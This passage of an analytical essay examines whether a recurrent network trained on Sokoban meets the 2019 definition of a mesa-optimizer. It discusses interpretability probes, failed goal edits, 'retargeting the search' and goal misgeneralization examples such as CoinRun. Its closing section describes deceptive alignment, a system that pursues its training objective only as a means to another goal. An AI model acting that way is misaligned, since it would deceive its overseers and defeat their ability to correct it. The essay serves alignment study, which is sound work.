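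Their two reasons are that the network has an internal planning process and that it has a learned value function, by which they mean the activations of the path channels. This function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the 0.1 points the agent loses at every step. They call the network a "model organism", a simple case researchers can study in the hope of learning about more complicated ones.

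The researchers' definition of a mesa-optimizer is weaker than the 2019 definition. They describe it as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, and in their conference slides as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. Neither version requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. In the slides, the researchers also claim only that they can identify "sort of a value function". Each part of the 2019 definition therefore has to be checked separately against the network.

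### Is there a search?

The network builds several routes for a box and abandons those that lead into a wall. Whether this counts as search is still disputed, but the behavior fits the first part of the 2019 definition reasonably well, because routes are a kind of plan and the network selects among them.

When the team announced its replication of the network in 2024, a reader asked whether the extra thinking time might only let the network compute more complicated features of the current board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The later experiments largely answer this objection for the routes of single boxes, because two rival routes can be active at the same time. The objection remains reasonable for the choice of which box goes to which target and in what order.

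### Is there an explicit objective?

There are several places where one might look for the network's objective.

| Candidate | What it encodes | Does it influence the agent's moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | How strongly a push is supported as part of a route | Yes |
| Target channels | Where the targets are | Yes, by helping to stop routes |
| Value head | The expected return | No, training uses it but the trained agent does not |
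| Encoder weights and kernels | How to start, extend and end routes | Yes |

The value head comes closest to the training objective, but a mesa-objective must be the criterion the system uses to choose. The trained agent chooses its moves from the policy output and would play the same way without its value estimate.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that one channel in the last layer marks target squares with an F1 score of 97.8 percent. Another is positive at targets and boxes that the agent still has to deal with, and negative where a box is already on a target, with F1 scores of about 93 percent for both. These channels map the targets but do not specify what should happen to them, even though the second resembles a list of unfinished tasks. A network rewarded for keeping boxes off the targets would need the same map.

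The path channels are a better candidate for an objective function, because their activations determine which route the agent takes. However, an objective function should give the same plan the same score every time. In the experiment with a long and a short route, the network's preference reversed when the researchers initially filled in one fewer square of the long route. The activations therefore depend on both the route and how it grew. The running scores in a tree search also depend on the search so far, but they estimate something the program defines separately, such as winning the game. Researchers have found no such separate definition of success in the Sokoban network.

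The agent's weights determine where routes start and end, so in effect they encode the goal of connecting boxes to targets. But the weights of any trained network encode what it does, so if this counts as explicit representation, requiring a mesa-optimizer to represent its objective explicitly excludes almost no trained network.

Whether the network meets the definition, and how well, depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". On a lenient reading, the network only has to compute a number for each option and choose the option with the higher number, which is roughly what the path channels do. On a stricter reading, some part of the network must specify what counts as success, so that one could use that part to judge a plan without running the rest of the planning process. The evidence does not show that the Sokoban network has such a part. Hubinger and colleagues do not say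 how strictly they meant the phrase, and they warned in 2019 that without a precise definition of "optimizer" it would be hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer.

#### The next-target probe

One experiment bears on whether researchers can edit the agent's goal, though it may not test this directly. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, and it achieved an F1 score of 54.3 percent. When they edited the activations to try to make the agent choose a different target, the agent did so in only 4.6 percent of cases, or 13.2 percent on their more lenient best-case measure.

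The failed edits are weak evidence that the agent's goal cannot be edited, because they were attempts to change only its next target, which is a step towards that goal. Even if every edit had worked, the agent would still have been putting boxes on targets, but in a different order.

The edit may also have been too small. As with their other probes, the researchers changed the activations at only one square, so the rest of the hidden state still contained a route to the old target. Some edits may also have been impossible for the agent to follow, because a box often cannot reach another target.

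The probe could also have found the wrong activations, as the agent-direction probe seems to have done. Or the network may have no separate variable for the next target, and the agent may just fill whichever target has a route ready first. In that case, changing the target would require changing the route, and edits to routes often work.

A more informative experiment would be to add a false target on an empty floor square in the target channels and erase a real one, while leaving the image unchanged. The encoder also starts routes at targets directly from the image, so the researchers would have to cancel that signal too. If a backward route grew from the false target and the agent pushed a box there, the experiment would show that one part of the network's goal, the location of the targets, can be edited. It would not show that researchers could replace the goal with something other than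 moving boxes to marked squares.

### Does the missing step cost matter?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference between the learned value function and the reward benign. The agent normally still takes short routes. When the researchers made it choose the longer of two routes, it could still solve the level, so the mistake wasted moves but did not send a box to the wrong place.

The missing step cost is probably not a difference in goals. Breadth-first search does not compare the lengths of routes either, but it still favors short routes because it explores them first. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly attribute their network's preference for short routes to the kernels that extend them.

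This creates a problem for the claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which requires an explicit objective that differs from the reward. If the objective consists only of the path activations, it is fairly explicit and differs from the reward, but it leaves out part of what determines the agent's choices. If the objective also includes the way routes grow, it is no longer explicitly represented and differs much less from the reward.

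The missing step cost is also not yet an example of pseudo-alignment, which would require an environment where the network pursues its own objective at the expense of the reward. The longer-route result does not qualify, because the researchers wrote the routes into the hidden state and have not shown that the network makes the same choice without this intervention.

### A narrow solver or a harmless mesa-optimizer

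One can accept all of these findings and still disagree about what to call the network.

The case for calling the network a narrow solver starts with how it finds routes. Routes grow from boxes and targets, stop at walls and suppress each other. This procedure achieves one kind of result, and the network contains nothing it could use to evaluate whether another result would be better. Saying that the network wants boxes on targets only describes what the procedure does. On this view, the network is closer to a very elaborate bottle cap than to a planner with a goal. The base optimizer found a procedure that happens to explore alternatives, and the goal exists only in the fact that training selected this procedure over others.

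The researcher who worked out how the maze-solving network fills dead ends considered it technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two squares. But he thought it of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers, because it can optimize for only a narrow range of goals. The same objection applies to the Sokoban network, although its task is richer.

The opposing case is that the definition does not mention the range of goals. An A* program for Sokoban can only put boxes on targets, yet it is plainly an optimizer. A mesa-optimizer also does not have to be powerful or misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "robustly aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective everywhere, so they thought harmless ones were possible. The Sokoban network represents actions it never takes and rejects some of them because of where they would lead, although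 nobody programmed it to do so. If researchers withhold the term until a system has a neat objective function stored in one place, they may never apply it to a neural network, however dangerous the network is.

This last point is a good argument for a looser definition, but it doesn't show that the network meets the existing one. The A* program has a separate goal check that a programmer could replace, and the Sokoban network has no known equivalent. The network seems best described as a learned planner whose objective is mostly implicit. It is a mesa-optimizer by the definition Taufeeque and colleagues use and a borderline case by the definition they cite.

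The label "mesa-optimizer" matters less than the predictions people draw from it. Hubinger and colleagues were interested in explicit objectives because they expected a system with one to pursue it flexibly, even by means its training had never rewarded. Their example is humans, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who build computers and sometimes decide not to have children. The Sokoban network's flexibility is limited to finding new routes for boxes.

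### Retargeting the search

A separate objective could also make a system easier to fix. In 2022, John Wentworth proposed a method called "retargeting the search". He assumed that an advanced AI system will contain a general-purpose search process that takes a target as input, and that some of the system's internal concepts will correspond to things people care about. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find the search process and the concept that best expresses what they want, then make that concept the target. They would not need to write down a complete objective or retrain the system.

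Wentworth expects such a process because a capable planner constantly sets itself subgoals. To travel abroad, for example, a person needs a ticket, and to buy the ticket they need money. Learning a separate search for every subgoal would be wasteful, so training should favour one search that accepts many targets.

The Sokoban network has a subgoal of this kind, because the agent must get behind a box before pushing it. But the network does not seem to use one search for both problems. It has separate channels and extension kernels for the agent's routes and the boxes' routes. This is weak evidence against Wentworth's assumption, because a small network with only two kinds of route to find has little to gain from a general method.

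The method would also be harder to apply if the goal shares its weights with the world model. In the Sokoban network, changing the extension kernels to create a new preference could also reduce how far ahead the network plans. If the two are entangled, there may be no single place to write a new goal, and researchers would have to train the network further, which again selects for behaviour and leaves the internal goal unspecified.

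Entanglement could also make a system safer, because a system that cannot apply its knowledge to a new goal is less able to pursue an unexpected goal in inventive ways. This is limited reassurance, since a system can still cause harm by doing exactly what it learned to do in a situation where that is no longer appropriate.

### Goal misgeneralization without a mesa-optimizer

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles competently.

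Shah and colleagues gave further examples the same year. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points.

Goal misgeneralization does not require internal search. An agent could show it in CoinRun by following the rule "go right, and jump if something is in the way". Both groups identify goal misgeneralization from behaviour, whether the agent plans or follows habits. The last step of the 2019 argument can therefore be true even if the first is false. A pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizer is one possible cause of goal misgeneralization, and a badly chosen heuristic is another.

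Evidence that a network is not a mesa-optimizer would not show that it is safe. But search could let a network pursue a wrong goal in more situations, because a planner could find new ways to achieve the goal when conditions change, while a habit is more likely to stop working.

The known failures of the Sokoban network, such as routes that fade on large levels, are failures of ability, and there is no sign that the network is competently pursuing something else. The training set-up also leaves little room for a competing goal. Each type of square has its own colour, so "put boxes on targets" and "put boxes on red squares" are the same task on every board. Researchers would have to change which squares earn a reward to separate the two, and it would not be surprising if the network then kept pushing boxes onto the red squares.

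### From Sokoban to larger systems

The Sokoban research gives the most support to the first step of the argument. Ordinary model-free training produced a network that represents alternative plans and chooses between them, and Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in all five networks they trained. This is more than Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019, when they thought mesa-optimization would occur mainly in more advanced systems and that producing it in an existing one would probably require an artificial set-up. Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a small network, that same year. One could reply that their set-up was somewhat artificial, since they chose a game that is hard to play without planning and a network that computes several times before each move.

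Support for the second step is much weaker. The path activations leave out something that the reward includes, but it is unclear whether this amounts to a different objective. The Sokoban findings don't support the third step, because nobody has shown the network competently pursuing a different goal on an ordinary board. The evidence for that step comes from goal misgeneralization in other agents, which researchers demonstrated without needing to find a mesa-optimizer.

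The Sokoban results make it more credible that large language models, or the agents built on them, contain mesa-optimizers, because they show that gradient descent can find a planner by itself. They don't establish that these systems do contain them. Language models have different architectures from the Sokoban networks and learn from different data, and Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. The results are also weak evidence of how often gradient descent finds a planner, since all of the closely studied networks play the same game and most have the same design.

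The finding that the mismatch is harmless does not generalize beyond Sokoban either. In Sokoban, the reward follows the intended goal closely, and the network can only move around a small board. For a system that acts in the world, many more goals would have earned the same reward in training.

Researchers may not be able to find a larger system's objective by the same methods. The Sokoban network's hidden state has the shape of the board, so they could look at a channel and see a route. They labelled 96 channels by hand and knew the goal in advance, but still could not find an explicit representation of it. A larger system might have a clearer objective, particularly if it has to plan for many different goals, but researchers probably could not read it from a spatial layout.

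The Sokoban network is even less informative about deceptive alignment, the most serious danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe. In that scenario, a mesa-optimizer understands its training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. This requires a model of its own training, but the Sokoban network observes only walls, boxes, targets and the agent. The absence of deception in this network is therefore no evidence about systems that know they are in training.
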